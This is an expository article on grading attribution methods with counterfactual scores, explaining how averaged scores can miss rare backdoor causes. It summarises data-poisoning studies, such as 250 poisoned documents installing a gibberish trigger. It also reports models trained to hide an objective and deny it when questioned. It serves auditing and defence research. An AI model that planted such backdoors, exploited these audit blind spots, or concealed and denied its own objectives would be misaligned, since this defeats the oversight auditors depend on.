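# Average-case counterfactual scores and rare safety-critical causes in model auditing

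## What does a counterfactual score measure?

Attribution in machine learning means tracing a trained model's behaviour back to its causes, which might be training examples, parts of the network, or steps of the training run. An attribution method gives each possible cause a number for how much it contributed to one chosen output of the model. Many such methods exist and they often disagree, so researchers need a way to grade them. They usually use a counterfactual score. To compute it, they make many random changes to the possible causes, use the method to predict how the output will change each time, and measure how well the predictions track the actual changes.

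Safety auditors tend to look for the few documents or components behind one bad behaviour, which ordinary inputs may never trigger. Whether a high counterfactual score predicts success at that task depends on how researchers compute the score.

### A model that breaks on one phrase

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on text to which they had added a few hundred poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary public text, followed by a fixed phrase and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens (words or pieces of words). The trained models produced gibberish when the phrase appeared in the prompt and wrote normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but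 not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Suppose an auditor is examining that largest model. She has seen the gibberish, knows the phrase that triggers it, and has all 260 billion tokens of training text. She wants to find the 250 documents or, failing that, the parts of the network that produce gibberish in response to the phrase.

The terms for her problem come from computer security. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Each document the adversary plants is a poisoned example. A backdoor is a behaviour the adversary chooses that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In the early demonstration on images, the attackers added a small patch to some of the training pictures and relabelled them, and the classifier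 then put any picture with the patch into the attackers' class. NIST adds that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would harm the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious. The query is the input for which the auditor wants to explain the model's behaviour, and a triggered query is one that contains the trigger.

A hidden objective is a looser notion. It is a goal that a model pursues on some inputs and does not disclose. Researchers plant these too, so that they have a case where they know the right answer. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with small add-on sets of weights, each trained to promote one agenda. One add-on promoted Lunaria Mousse, a dessert brand that does not exist, and another argued for Ptolemaic epicycles. The agendas appeared on the audit prompts but not on harmless control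 prompts. Asking a model directly may not reveal its objective. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers gave models a hidden objective and instructed them to conceal it. The models denied having one so consistently that direct questioning scored zero as a detector until the researchers trained them to confess.

### Data, components and training steps

Data attribution gives a score to every training example. The most literal method is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes the example, trains the model again, and measures how the output changes. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, point out that this takes one full retraining per example, which is impractical on a large dataset. Practical methods approximate it. Influence functions, the best-known family, use gradients to estimate how the output would change if one example counted very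 slightly more in training. A positive influence means the example makes the model worse on a given query if the output is the model's loss (its error), but better if the output is the model's confidence in the right answer.

Component attribution does the same for parts of the trained network. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) defines a component as any unit with its own parameters in the network's computation, such as an attention head, a convolution filter or a single row of a weight matrix. The researcher chooses the level of detail, then tests a component's contribution by ablating it, which means overriding it, most simply by setting its weights to zero. Shah and colleagues warn that ablation is not the same as removal. The rest of the network still receives a signal from the ablated part, though an unusual one, and the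 scores describe how the network responds to that signal.

Trajectory attribution scores steps or stages of training. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define a stage's effect by comparing the actual final model with the one the run would have produced if it had skipped only that stage's updates. Without retraining, they estimate the effect of each step in the stage, carry it forward through the later updates, and add up the results. The timing of an example can matter as much as whether it appears at all. For *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), researchers inserted one 194-token passage at step 200 of a 9,536-step training run and compared the run with a twin that was bit-for-bit identical up to step 199. At the final step, they could no longer detect the insertion's effect.

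The three overlap. TracIn, for instance, follows the training path but scores training examples. At each step it multiplies the gradient for a training example by the gradient for the query, and it sums the results over the run. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that data and component attribution rely on the same few techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute behaviour to. Most methods also treat the effect of a group as the sum of the effects of its members. This matters a great deal for grading, because any list of scores can then be used to predict a group's effect.

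### The linear datamodeling score

Predicting a model's behaviour requires an output function, a rule that turns the behaviour into a number. That number could be the loss on the query, a logit (the raw value the network assigns to an answer before converting values into probabilities), or a margin. Shah and colleagues define the margin as the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the wrong classes, so a positive value means the model got the query right.

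The standard metric for evaluating data attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced along with an attribution method of the same name. The LDS is computed as follows for a training set of $n$ examples and a method that gives example $i$ the score $\tau_i(q)$ on query $q$.

1. Choose a kept fraction $\alpha$ and draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each containing $\alpha n$ examples.
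2. Train a new model on each subset and record its output on the query, $f_q(S_j)$.
3. Predict that output by adding up the scores of the examples present in the subset.
4. Take the Spearman correlation between the $m$ predictions and the $m$ real outputs.
5. Repeat for every query and average the correlations.

In symbols, with $Q$ queries:

$$g_q(S_j)=\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i(q), \qquad \mathrm{LDS}=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q}\rho\Big(\{g_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{f_q(S_j)\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

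The method computes the scores $\tau_i(q)$ once, cannot revise them after the retraining, and must use the same scores for all $m$ subsets.

The $\rho$ here is Spearman's correlation, which is easiest to explain by way of Pearson's. Pearson's correlation is the covariance of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1, and reaches 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Spearman's is the same calculation after replacing every number by its rank in its own list. If there are no ties it reduces to

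$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_j$ is the difference between the predicted rank and the real rank of subset $j$.

In a toy case with four training examples, A, B, C and D, and a kept fraction of one half, there are six ways to choose which two to keep. Suppose an attribution method scores the examples 4, 2, 1 and 0 on some query, and retraining on each pair produces the margins below.

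| Examples kept | Predicted output | Rank | Margin after retraining | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 6 | 2.1 | 5 |
| A, C | 5 | 5 | 2.4 | 6 |
| A, D | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 |
| B, C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 2 |
| B, D | 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| C, D | 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 |

Four of the subsets are out by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. Now suppose that on a second query the method does much worse, with squared rank differences that sum to 28. That gives 1 − 168/210 = 0.20. If these are the only two queries, the method's LDS is about 0.54. (With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the pairs A, D and B, C would have tied at 3. Tied values usually share the average of their ranks.)

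The predictions in the table run from 1 to 6 and the margins from −0.8 to 2.4. This difference in range does not affect either correlation, because neither changes when all the predictions are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive factor. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that Spearman's correlation also stays the same under any transformation that preserves order, so it does not measure whether predicted changes have the right size. On the first query, the Pearson correlation is 0.93. If the margin for A, C were 24 instead of 2.4, Pearson would drop to 0.48, while Spearman would stay at 0.89.

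Real evaluations need far more computation. Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set, trained five models on every subset, and averaged the correlations over 2,000 queries. That is 500 training runs to grade methods on one dataset, although the same runs can be reused for every method. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) report in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that LDS has nonetheless become standard practice. The data attribution library *dattri* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes LDS and two other measures: the Pearson correlation between predicted and real leave-one-out effects, and success at finding training examples with flipped labels.

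What counts as a good LDS depends on the set-up. Vary and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter language model, on random halves of a small text dataset, and a widely used version of influence functions (EK-FAC) scored 0.464. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, report 0.96 for their own method on an image classifier, against 0.25 for earlier methods. However, they removed only a random 1% of the training data each time and held all the randomness in training fixed. The two tests measure different things, so the 0.464 and the 0.96 should not be compared.

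### The version for components

The same idea carries over to the inside of a network. Shah and colleagues draw random subsets of components, switch off one subset at a time, run the query through what remains, and record the margin. The prediction is a constant plus the scores of all the components still switched on:

$$g_q(C') = b_q + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i(q)$$

Here $C'$ is the set of ablated components, $w_i(q)$ is the score of component $i$, and $b_q$ is the constant. A positive score therefore means that the component raises the margin, and ablating it lowers the predicted margin. The grade for one query is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real margins over a new set of random ablations, and the overall grade is the average over test examples.

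Each intervention requires only a pass through the network, with no retraining, so researchers can run many more of them. In an image classifier with 2,306 filters, Shah and colleagues estimated the scores from 50,000 ablations, each removing 10% of the filters (about 230). For a larger classifier with 22,720 filters, they ran 100,000 ablations of 5% each. Their method, COAR, fits the linear formula above to the results to get the scores. The exact counterpart in data attribution is the datamodel, a linear model fitted to the outputs of many retrained networks to predict a query's output from which training examples were present. Park and colleagues treat datamodels as a kind of oracle for LDS because the fitting procedure optimizes very nearly what LDS measures.

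Park and colleagues write $\alpha$ for the share of the training data that a random subset keeps, but Shah and colleagues write it for the share of components that they switch off. Raising $\alpha$ from 50% to 99% therefore makes the data interventions gentler, while raising it from 5% to 50% makes the component interventions much more severe. An ablated fraction of 5% leaves 95% of the network in place, so its counterpart in data attribution is a kept fraction of 95%, well above the usual 50%. The two kinds of score also use different correlations, Spearman for data and Pearson for components, but Vary and colleagues computed LDS both ways in 220 settings and found gaps of at most about 0.02.

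### What the score averages over

A published score is one number for a method on a dataset, produced by averaging or compressing over interventions, queries, training runs and the behaviour itself.

The correlation for a single query summarizes how the method did across all the random subsets, weighted equally. Each subset is a large intervention. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, every subset leaves out 25,000 of them, so no single retraining isolates the effect of one image or a particular handful. The subsets are also a tiny sample of the possible ones, which adds further error. Vary and colleagues show that the ordinary Spearman estimate is systematically biased when there are few subsets, and that averaging over more queries does not remove the bias. With a correction, they needed only 32 subsets to reach the accuracy that otherwise took 96.

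The score also depends on which queries are averaged. Park and colleagues sampled theirs uniformly from the ordinary validation data, and Shah and colleagues averaged over ordinary test examples. The average includes triggered queries only if the evaluator adds them. The mean also doesn't show how much scores vary between queries. In the toy case, the mean of 0.54 comes from one query at 0.89 and another at 0.20.

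Training runs need a little more explanation. Training twice on identical data gives two different models, because the initial weights and the order of the batches are random; *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) accordingly treats the trained model as a random variable. The real outputs in an LDS evaluation are therefore averages over several runs per subset, as stand-ins for the expected output. Ilyas and Engstrom spell out what follows. The expected squared error of any prediction splits into two parts:

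$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Better attribution can shrink the first term but not the second. So the usual methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how the audited model would have behaved if it had been trained on different data. Ilyas and Engstrom make the second term zero by fixing the starting weights and the data order. Component scores avoid the problem because they concern a single trained network.

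Averaging over a handful of runs also leaves some noise, which lowers the score. If $\lambda$ is the variance from training randomness divided by the variance from the choice of subset, then with $R$ runs per subset the Pearson version of LDS equals its noise-free value divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. Vary and colleagues found a median $\lambda$ of 3.43 for their CIFAR-10 classifier. With the usual five runs, a method that predicted every expected output perfectly would score only about 0.77 on a query with that much noise. For a language model on a question-answering task, they found a median of 0.19, at which the same method would score about 0.98. Some of the difference between scores on two datasets can therefore come from training noise rather than the attribution method.

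Finally, the output function reduces the behaviour to a single number. For a classifier, the margin on one image loses little that matters to an auditor, but a single number loses more when the behaviour is several hundred tokens of gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted an attack as successful when the trigger raised perplexity per token by more than 50. To compute a counterfactual score for the same backdoor, an evaluator would need a similar number for every retrained or ablated model, perhaps the loss on one fixed stretch of nonsense after the trigger phrase. For a model with a hidden bias towards the brand Lunaria Mousse, the number might be the log-probability of the brand name after one particular question about dessert.

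## How can a method score well and still miss a decisive cause?

A cause is decisive if removing it makes the behaviour disappear. In the model that writes gibberish after a trigger phrase, the 250 poisoned documents together are decisive. An attribution method can give such a cause no weight and still get a high counterfactual score. This can happen because triggered queries are a tiny part of the average, each poisoned example has only a small effect, the behaviour survives every random intervention, or several components have to fail at once before anything changes.

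### Averaging over queries

The overall score is a mean over queries, so a complete failure on a few of them barely changes it. Suppose one query in 1,000 is triggered, and a method scores 0.5 on ordinary queries but 0 on triggered ones. Its mean is only 0.0005 lower than if it had scored 0.5 on every query. Even if the method ranked the retrained models exactly backwards on triggered queries, giving a correlation of −1, its mean would be only 0.0015 lower.

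An evaluator could not detect a change that small. Park and colleagues averaged scores across 2,000 queries. If scores varied between queries with a standard deviation of 0.1 (an invented but modest figure), the standard error of that average would be about 0.002, four times the loss. Triggered queries would have to make up 2% of the test set to lower the mean by 0.01. Even one triggered query in 1,000 is a generous assumption, since an ordinary test set probably contains none.

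Adding more ordinary queries to the evaluation doesn't help. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, so a poisoned example's true weight on those queries is close to zero, and a method is correct to give it zero there.

Some published averages hide failures on individual queries, although the known cases don't involve backdoors. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) retrained a 50-million-parameter language model on many subsets of its data and checked how well several methods predicted the results on five benchmarks. TracIn's average benchmark-level correlation was 0.174, and only 64.5% of the individual evaluation units had a positive correlation. For their own method the figures were 0.361 and 91.7%, so the correlation was still zero or negative for about one unit in twelve.

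### Many small weights

An evaluator can score triggered queries separately so that they aren't averaged with the rest. But even on a triggered query, a method can miss the poisoned examples and still score well if each of those examples contributes little.

To see why, take the case most favourable to attribution, in which the output is exactly additive. Each training example $i$ stays in the random subset independently with probability $\alpha$, and adds $w_i$ to the output if it does. With $x_i$ equal to 1 for the examples that stay and 0 for the rest,

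$$f(S)=\sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(f)=\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i^2 .$$

Now suppose a method has the exact weight of every example outside some set $R$ and gives the members of $R$ zero. Its prediction $g$ is the same sum without $R$. Since the examples come and go independently, the covariance of $f$ and $g$ is just the variance of $g$, and the Pearson correlation is

$$\mathrm{corr}(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum_{i\in R}w_i^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}} .$$

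The fraction under the root is the set's share of the variance. The kept fraction has cancelled out.

Suppose there are 10,000 clean examples, half with weight +1 and half with weight −1, and 100 poisoned examples, each with weight +3. The squared weights sum to 10,000 for the clean examples and 900 for the poisoned ones, so the poisoned examples' share is 900/10,900, or 8.3%. The method that misses all the poisoned examples still scores 0.958. Yet removing them lowers the output by 300, which is 5.7 times the output's standard deviation of about 52 across random halves of the data.

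The opposite method, which gives each of the 100 poisons its correct weight and every clean example zero, has a correlation of only 0.29, the square root of the poisons' share. An evaluator who went by the score would prefer the method that finds none of the poisons.

This happens because the effect of removing examples is the sum of their weights, whereas correlation depends on the squares of those weights. If $k$ equal poisons have a combined effect of $T$, each has weight $T/k$ and their squares sum to $T^2/k$. Missing the poisons therefore lowers the correlation less when the same total effect is spread over more of them. The table varies only the number of poisons, with the clean examples and the total effect of 300 held fixed.

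| Poisoned examples | Weight of each | Score of a method that misses them all | Effect of removing them all, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.316 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.725 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.958 | 5.7 |
| 250 | 1.2 | 0.982 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.996 | 6.0 |

Random subsets almost never come close to testing the poisons' full effect. A random half contains about 50 of the 100 poisons, give or take 5, so their combined contribution is about 150, give or take 15. The chance that it contains none is $2^{-100}$.

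The derivation uses Pearson's correlation and assumes that each example is included independently. With Spearman's correlation and roughly normal outputs, the correlation falls from 0.958 to 0.954. Real evaluations usually draw subsets of a fixed size, which changes the correlation here by less than 0.001, but only because the clean weights cancel. If all 10,000 clean weights were +1, each extra poisoned example in a fixed-size subset would displace a clean one, raising the output and lowering the prediction. The correlation would then be −1, and the failure would be obvious.

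### Saturation

So far, removing each poison has changed the output a little. A real backdoor may behave more like a threshold, as the pretraining experiments with the gibberish backdoor suggest. In those experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to install the backdoor, but 100 were not.

Suppose the training set contains 500 poisons and any 100 are enough to install the backdoor. A random half of the training set contains about 250 of them, with a standard deviation of about 11. A subset would lose the backdoor only if its poison count were more than 13 standard deviations below the average, so every retrained model in the evaluation has the backdoor. If the output function is whether the attack succeeds, the real outputs are all the same and the correlation is undefined. If the output function is a noisier measure of attack success, the score may largely measure how well methods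 predict noise.

No attribution method can fix this by being more accurate. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, proved that when each training example is included independently, the best linear datamodel gives each example a weight equal to its average effect over random subsets. In the illustration, adding one poison matters only if exactly 99 of the other 499 are present, which has a probability below $10^{-40}$ in random halves. The best linear datamodel therefore gives every poison a weight of almost zero. Each weight is correct, even though removing all 500 poisons takes the attack from certain success to failure.

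Saunshi and colleagues analyse a similar threshold, where a model answers a query correctly only when more than half of a special set of examples is present. When the kept fraction is above one half, removing a sizeable part of the set has an effect larger than the sum of the individual effects, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed.

They also show that a different output function can remove the problem. If the probability of the right answer follows a smooth S-shaped curve as special examples are added, it flattens out near 1, but the log-odds keep rising in a straight line. On that scale, a group's effect is exactly the sum of its members' effects. An auditor is therefore better off using a margin or a log-probability than a count of successful attacks. This helps only if the margin keeps growing as poisoned examples are added, which she can't assume because researchers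 have observed saturation in poisoned CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The evaluator could also retrain on smaller subsets. Keeping 20% of the training data leaves about 100 of the 500 poisons, give or take 9, and roughly half the retrained models lose the backdoor. But the useful range is narrow. At 30% the average is 150 poisons, about five standard deviations above the threshold, and nearly every model has the backdoor, while at 10% the average is 50 and practically none has it. To choose a useful fraction, the evaluator would need to know roughly how many poisons there are and how many are enough to create the backdoor.

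The same trade-off exists without an attacker. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical picture of a plane against a blue sky. If the random training subsets are nearly complete, they always contain plenty of similar pictures, so no single one gets much weight even if their total effect is large. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, and the fit then spreads the effect among its members. For an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images, small subsets are worse, because so much else is missing that the fit can't isolate the effect of those few. In one example, a datamodel fitted on subsets containing 10% of the training data found near-duplicates of a test image that the 50% datamodel had missed. For other images it was the other way round.

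### Causes that act together

Random ablations of a network's components remove a smaller fraction at a time than random halves of the data do, and they have the opposite weakness of rarely removing two particular components at once.

Shah and colleagues ran 100,000 trials on their larger image classifier, each switching off a random 5% of the components. With these settings, a given component is off in about 5,000 trials, a given pair is off together in about 250, and a given triple in about 12. A given set of four is off together in less than one trial on average.

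Suppose that any one of three components can carry a backdoor by itself. On a triggered query, the margin in favour of the attacker's class falls by 10 if all three are off, and otherwise doesn't change. Switching off one component therefore matters only in the 0.25% of cases where the other two are also off, so its average effect is 10 × 0.0025 = 0.025. If only one component carried the backdoor, its average effect would be 10.

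Suppose the rest of the network gives the margin a variance of 1, spread evenly over that classifier's 22,720 components. Each ordinary component then has a weight of about 0.03, so the three that carry the backdoor, with weights of 0.025, rank below all of them. A method that misses these three but gets everything else exactly right still scores $1/\sqrt{1.0125}$, or 0.994, because the rare joint failure adds only 0.0125 to the variance.

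Examining triples directly is also impractical because 22,720 components form about 2 trillion of them, and N random trials cannot rule out an effect much rarer than 1 in N. Switching off half the components in each trial would disable all three members of any given triple in about 12,500 trials and raise the three weights to 2.5, but the network might then no longer do anything recognisable.

The arrangement of the components matters as much as their number. If the backdoor needed all three in a chain, switching off any one would break it, and each would have a weight of about 9. Gentle ablations make chains easy to find but backups hard to find. Retraining on random halves of the training data can have the reverse problem. If a behaviour needs ten particular examples, only one random half in 1,024 contains all ten, so nearly every retrained model lacks the behaviour, even though deleting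 any one of the ten from the full training set would remove it.

### Where adding up scores fails

LDS grades every method on sums of its scores. According to *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024), a higher LDS may therefore mean either that a method is better or only that its scores fit an additive assumption that is wrong.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* contains a small example in which correct scores cannot be graded by correlation. The training data has four groups, and the model succeeds if it is given at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. The scores are Shapley values, which average each group's contribution over every order in which the groups could be added. By symmetry all four scores are equal, and they must sum to 1, so each is 1/4. If only two groups are kept, the predicted output is the sum of their scores, which is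 1/2 for all six pairs. But the model fails with groups 1 and 2 or groups 3 and 4, and succeeds with the other four pairs. Since the prediction never varies, its correlation with the actual results is undefined. A predictor that used the actual rule would have a correlation of 1.

Trained models showed a similar result. The researchers trained small transformers on subsets of eight data groups, in which two interchangeable groups taught each of three relations that the model had to chain together. One nonlinear datamodel predicted the results for new subsets with a rank correlation of 0.738. When they reduced it to one Shapley value per group and summed the values, the correlation fell to 0.386. In a version with 24 groups, they removed all three groups that taught one relation, which resembles a removal test on a cause with backups. The linear datamodel's error in predicting the effect was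 2.74, compared with 1.40 for the best tensor-network datamodel.

These tasks were built to have strong interactions, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does. The general limit comes from the theorem on linear datamodels. If $\theta_i$ is the best linear weight of example $i$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)=\alpha(1-\alpha)\sum_i\theta_i^2+B_{\ge 2},$$

where $B_{\ge 2}$ is the variance that comes from interactions between two or more examples. No sum of fixed scores can predict that second part. In an arithmetic task with eight data groups, the tensor-network researchers trained on all 256 subsets and found that interactions made up as much as 66% of the variance partway through training and about 22% at the end. The best additive predictor could therefore reach a Pearson correlation of at most about 0.58 at the first point and 0.88 at the second.

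For ordinary queries, the additive part often dominates. Saunshi and colleagues estimated the size of the interactions without fitting a datamodel, by training models on pairs of overlapping subsets and measuring how agreement between their outputs changed with the overlap. For almost half of 1,000 test examples, interactions made up less than a tenth of the output's mean square. The additive fit was worst for queries near the decision boundary. However, the mean square includes the square of the average output, so a query whose output never changes counts as a perfect fit, and a saturated backdoor would therefore score well.

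Duplicates are the interaction most relevant to poisoning, because poisoned examples tend to resemble one another. Min and colleagues explain the problem with a bound on how much a single training step on a set $T$ can improve the result on a query:

$$\Delta(T)\ \ge\ \eta\sum_{i\in T}\langle g,u_i\rangle-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\Big\|\sum_{i\in T}u_i\Big\|^2 .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the query's loss, $u_i$ is the direction in which example $i$ pushes the model, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. With $n$ identical examples, the first term grows in proportion to $n$ and the second in proportion to $n^2$, so by this estimate each additional copy contributes less than the one before. Adding up scores keeps only the first term. The bound covers one training step, not a whole run, and Min and colleagues treat it as a blueprint for their method.

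On a science question benchmark, the additive scores had a correlation of 0.285 with the actual results when the subsets kept 50% of the examples, and the version with extra terms had 0.503. At 99%, both had 0.210. Interactions may not account for all of the improvement at 50%, because one of the extra terms is itself a sum over single examples. The match at 99% makes sense because almost any effect looks additive when the subsets differ by very little. A high score on such small removals is weak evidence about a removal test, since removing a random 1% of the examples takes out only two or three of 250 poisons.

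Interactions between examples also distort an auditor's ranking. Suppose that either of two identical poisons, A and A′, raises the output by 10, and having both raises it no further. Two clean examples, B and C, add 3 and 2. Deleting only A or only A′ changes nothing, so an auditor who deletes one example at a time and picks the two with the largest effects will pick B and C. Removing B and C lowers the output by 5, while removing A and A′ would lower it by 10. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) calls A and A′ masked because they belong to the most influential pair but do not rank in the top two individually.

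Recalculating the scores after each deletion doesn't help her, because A still has no effect once B is gone. *Most Influential Subset Selection* identifies the same weakness in greedy searches of this kind, which cannot undo a wrong first choice. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) added a term for pairs of examples to the usual influence estimate, and noted that with this term, picking the examples with the highest individual scores was no longer optimal.

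Averaging over random subsets can help here, depending on the fraction $\alpha$ of the data kept. A matters only when A′ is missing, so its average effect is $10(1-\alpha)$. When half the data is kept, this effect is 5, and both poisons rank above B. When 90% is kept, it is 1, and both rank below C.

### When a miss is expensive

In some cases, a method cannot miss the poisons without scoring much lower. Suppose the 10,000 clean examples stay the same, but ten poisons with a weight of 50 each replace the 100 weak ones, the query is triggered, and the output is not saturated. The poisons now account for 25,000 of the 35,000 in squared weights, or 71% of the variance. A method that misses all ten falls to a correlation of 0.53, even if it is exact about everything else.

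The formula also gives a guarantee that works in the other direction. For an additive output with independent inclusion, any method that gives a set zero weight has a correlation of at most the square root of one minus the set's share, whatever it does with the other examples. So if a method has a noise-free correlation of $r$ on a query, the examples to which it gave no weight hold at most $1-r^2$ of the variance. If there are $k$ of them, removing them all can shift the output by at most

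$$2\sqrt{k\,(1-r^2)}$$

standard deviations, as measured across random halves. With $r=0.9$, a single missed example can shift the output by no more than 0.87 standard deviations, which is real protection. A missed set of 250 could shift it by 13.8. To be sure that no missed set of 250 could shift the output by more than one standard deviation, the auditor would need a correlation of at least 0.9995.

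There is good evidence that scores fitted to random subsets can find small decisive sets for ordinary queries. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels to 300,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on random halves of the training set. They then removed specific sets of 10 to 1,280 training images, retrained, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation was 0.98, though pooling sets of very different sizes makes a high figure easier to reach. They also used the datamodels to look for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make classifiers mislabel each of 300 random test images. For a fifth of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough, while the best alternative method needed to remove more than 600. Retraining without the selected set confirmed the result for over 90% of the 300 images.

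Those were natural images with no planted cause, and the datamodels were fitted to each query individually. An auditor can expect similar protection from a counterfactual score only if the evaluator computed it on triggered queries and reported it separately from the rest. The cause must also consist of a few examples or components that each have a large effect on the output on their own. If she knows the trigger, she can check part of this without knowing the cause by counting how many of the retrained or ablated models still show the behaviour. If all of them do and the margin hardly changes, the score on that query is no evidence of whether a method has found the cause.

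## Can training on random subsets reveal poisoned examples?

Training on random subsets can reveal poisoned examples, at least in image classifiers with hundreds of poisoned images or more. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) fitted datamodels to eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and used the weights to find the poisoned images without knowing the trigger. Retraining without the flagged images cut the attack's success rate to below 4% in all eight. For one of the eight, they first had to change the fraction of training images kept in each subset, and they knew to do so only because they had planted the poisons themselves.

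### Why a trigger looks like any other feature

A detector that uses only the training data has no basis for distinguishing a planted trigger from a natural feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The altered pictures were plausible and still correctly labelled, but the trained classifier became more likely to answer "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. They also found a trigger that nobody had planted. Adding a tennis ball to an ordinary ImageNet picture can make a classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier researchers had found that deer antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

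Every detection method therefore has to make some assumption about the attack. Some methods assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal representations, but an attacker who knows this can design poisons that don't. Others assume that the trigger is small, which is false if the trigger is a hat, for example. A third group assumes that training on poisoned examples never helps the model on clean ones, but this assumption can fail if the attacker keeps the correct labels.

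Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. They argue that if another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a detector would have no reason to prefer the planted one. That is reasonable for someone who wants a robust classifier, but less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether anyone tampered with the data, since the search may find an ordinary feature, such as tennis balls, instead of the planted trigger.

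### Feature strength and the search for it

A feature here is any yes-or-no property of an image, such as containing a red square. Suppose $p$ training images have it. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin on one of those images when the random training subset contains exactly $k$ of the others. For a poison with a changed label, the "correct" class is the attacker's, so a high margin means that the backdoor works. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

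$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k).$$

If $p$ images share a feature, a random subset that keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of the images contains about $\alpha p$ of them. The assumption is that, at $k=\alpha p$, the trigger is stronger by at least $\delta$ than every other feature that $p$ images share.

Nobody can list every feature, but datamodels give the approximate strength of any candidate set. Each training image serves as a query and gets its own datamodel, fitted only on networks that did not train on it. This is how the method manages without the trigger: the poisoned images are themselves triggered queries. If $w_{z,i}$ is the weight of image $i$ on query $z$, and $P$ is a set of $p$ images out of $n$, then

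$$s(\alpha p)\approx\frac1p\sum_{z\in P}\Big(\frac1p\sum_{i\in P}w_{z,i}-\frac1{n-p}\sum_{i\notin P}w_{z,i}\Big).$$

In words, it is the average weight that members of the set have on each other, minus the average weight that images outside the set have on them. The subtraction is needed because the subsets have a fixed size, so each extra poisoned image displaces a clean one. The approximation gets worse as the datamodels' prediction error grows, so the method also has to assume that the datamodels predict well.

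To detect the poisons, an auditor then searches a 50,000 by 50,000 table of weights for the set of images that most raise each other's margins. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that if the trigger's lead $\delta$ is large enough relative to the datamodels' error, the best set of size $p$ is exactly the set of poisons. But finding the best set is NP-hard in general, and the auditor does not know $p$. A commercial solver took several days on even a simplified version of the problem.

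They settled for an approximate search. For each of ten set sizes, from 10 to 5,120, they started from 1,000 random sets and repeatedly made the swap that most improved the total, until no swap helped. An image's final score is the number of finished sets that contain it, with smaller sets counting for more.

### What the search found

For each of the eight settings, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the data, which took about a day on 16 GPUs. In four settings, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned images. In the other four, the attacker poisoned only images that already belonged to the target class, so every label stayed correct. In two of those four, the attacker also distorted the images before adding the trigger, which makes the network rely more on the trigger. The researchers then deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% in setting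 2) and retrained.

| Setting | Attack | Poisoned share | Detection AUROC (%) | Accuracy on triggered images before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed labels | 1.5% | 94.3 | 19.9 | 85.1 |
| 2 | Changed labels | 5% | 92.3 | 12.9 | 83.1 |
| 3 | Changed labels | 1.5% | 74.4 | 49.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | Changed labels | 5% | 80.2 | 10.7 | 83.7 |
| 5 | Correct labels, distorted images | 1.5% | 93.4 | 75.6 | 83.7 |
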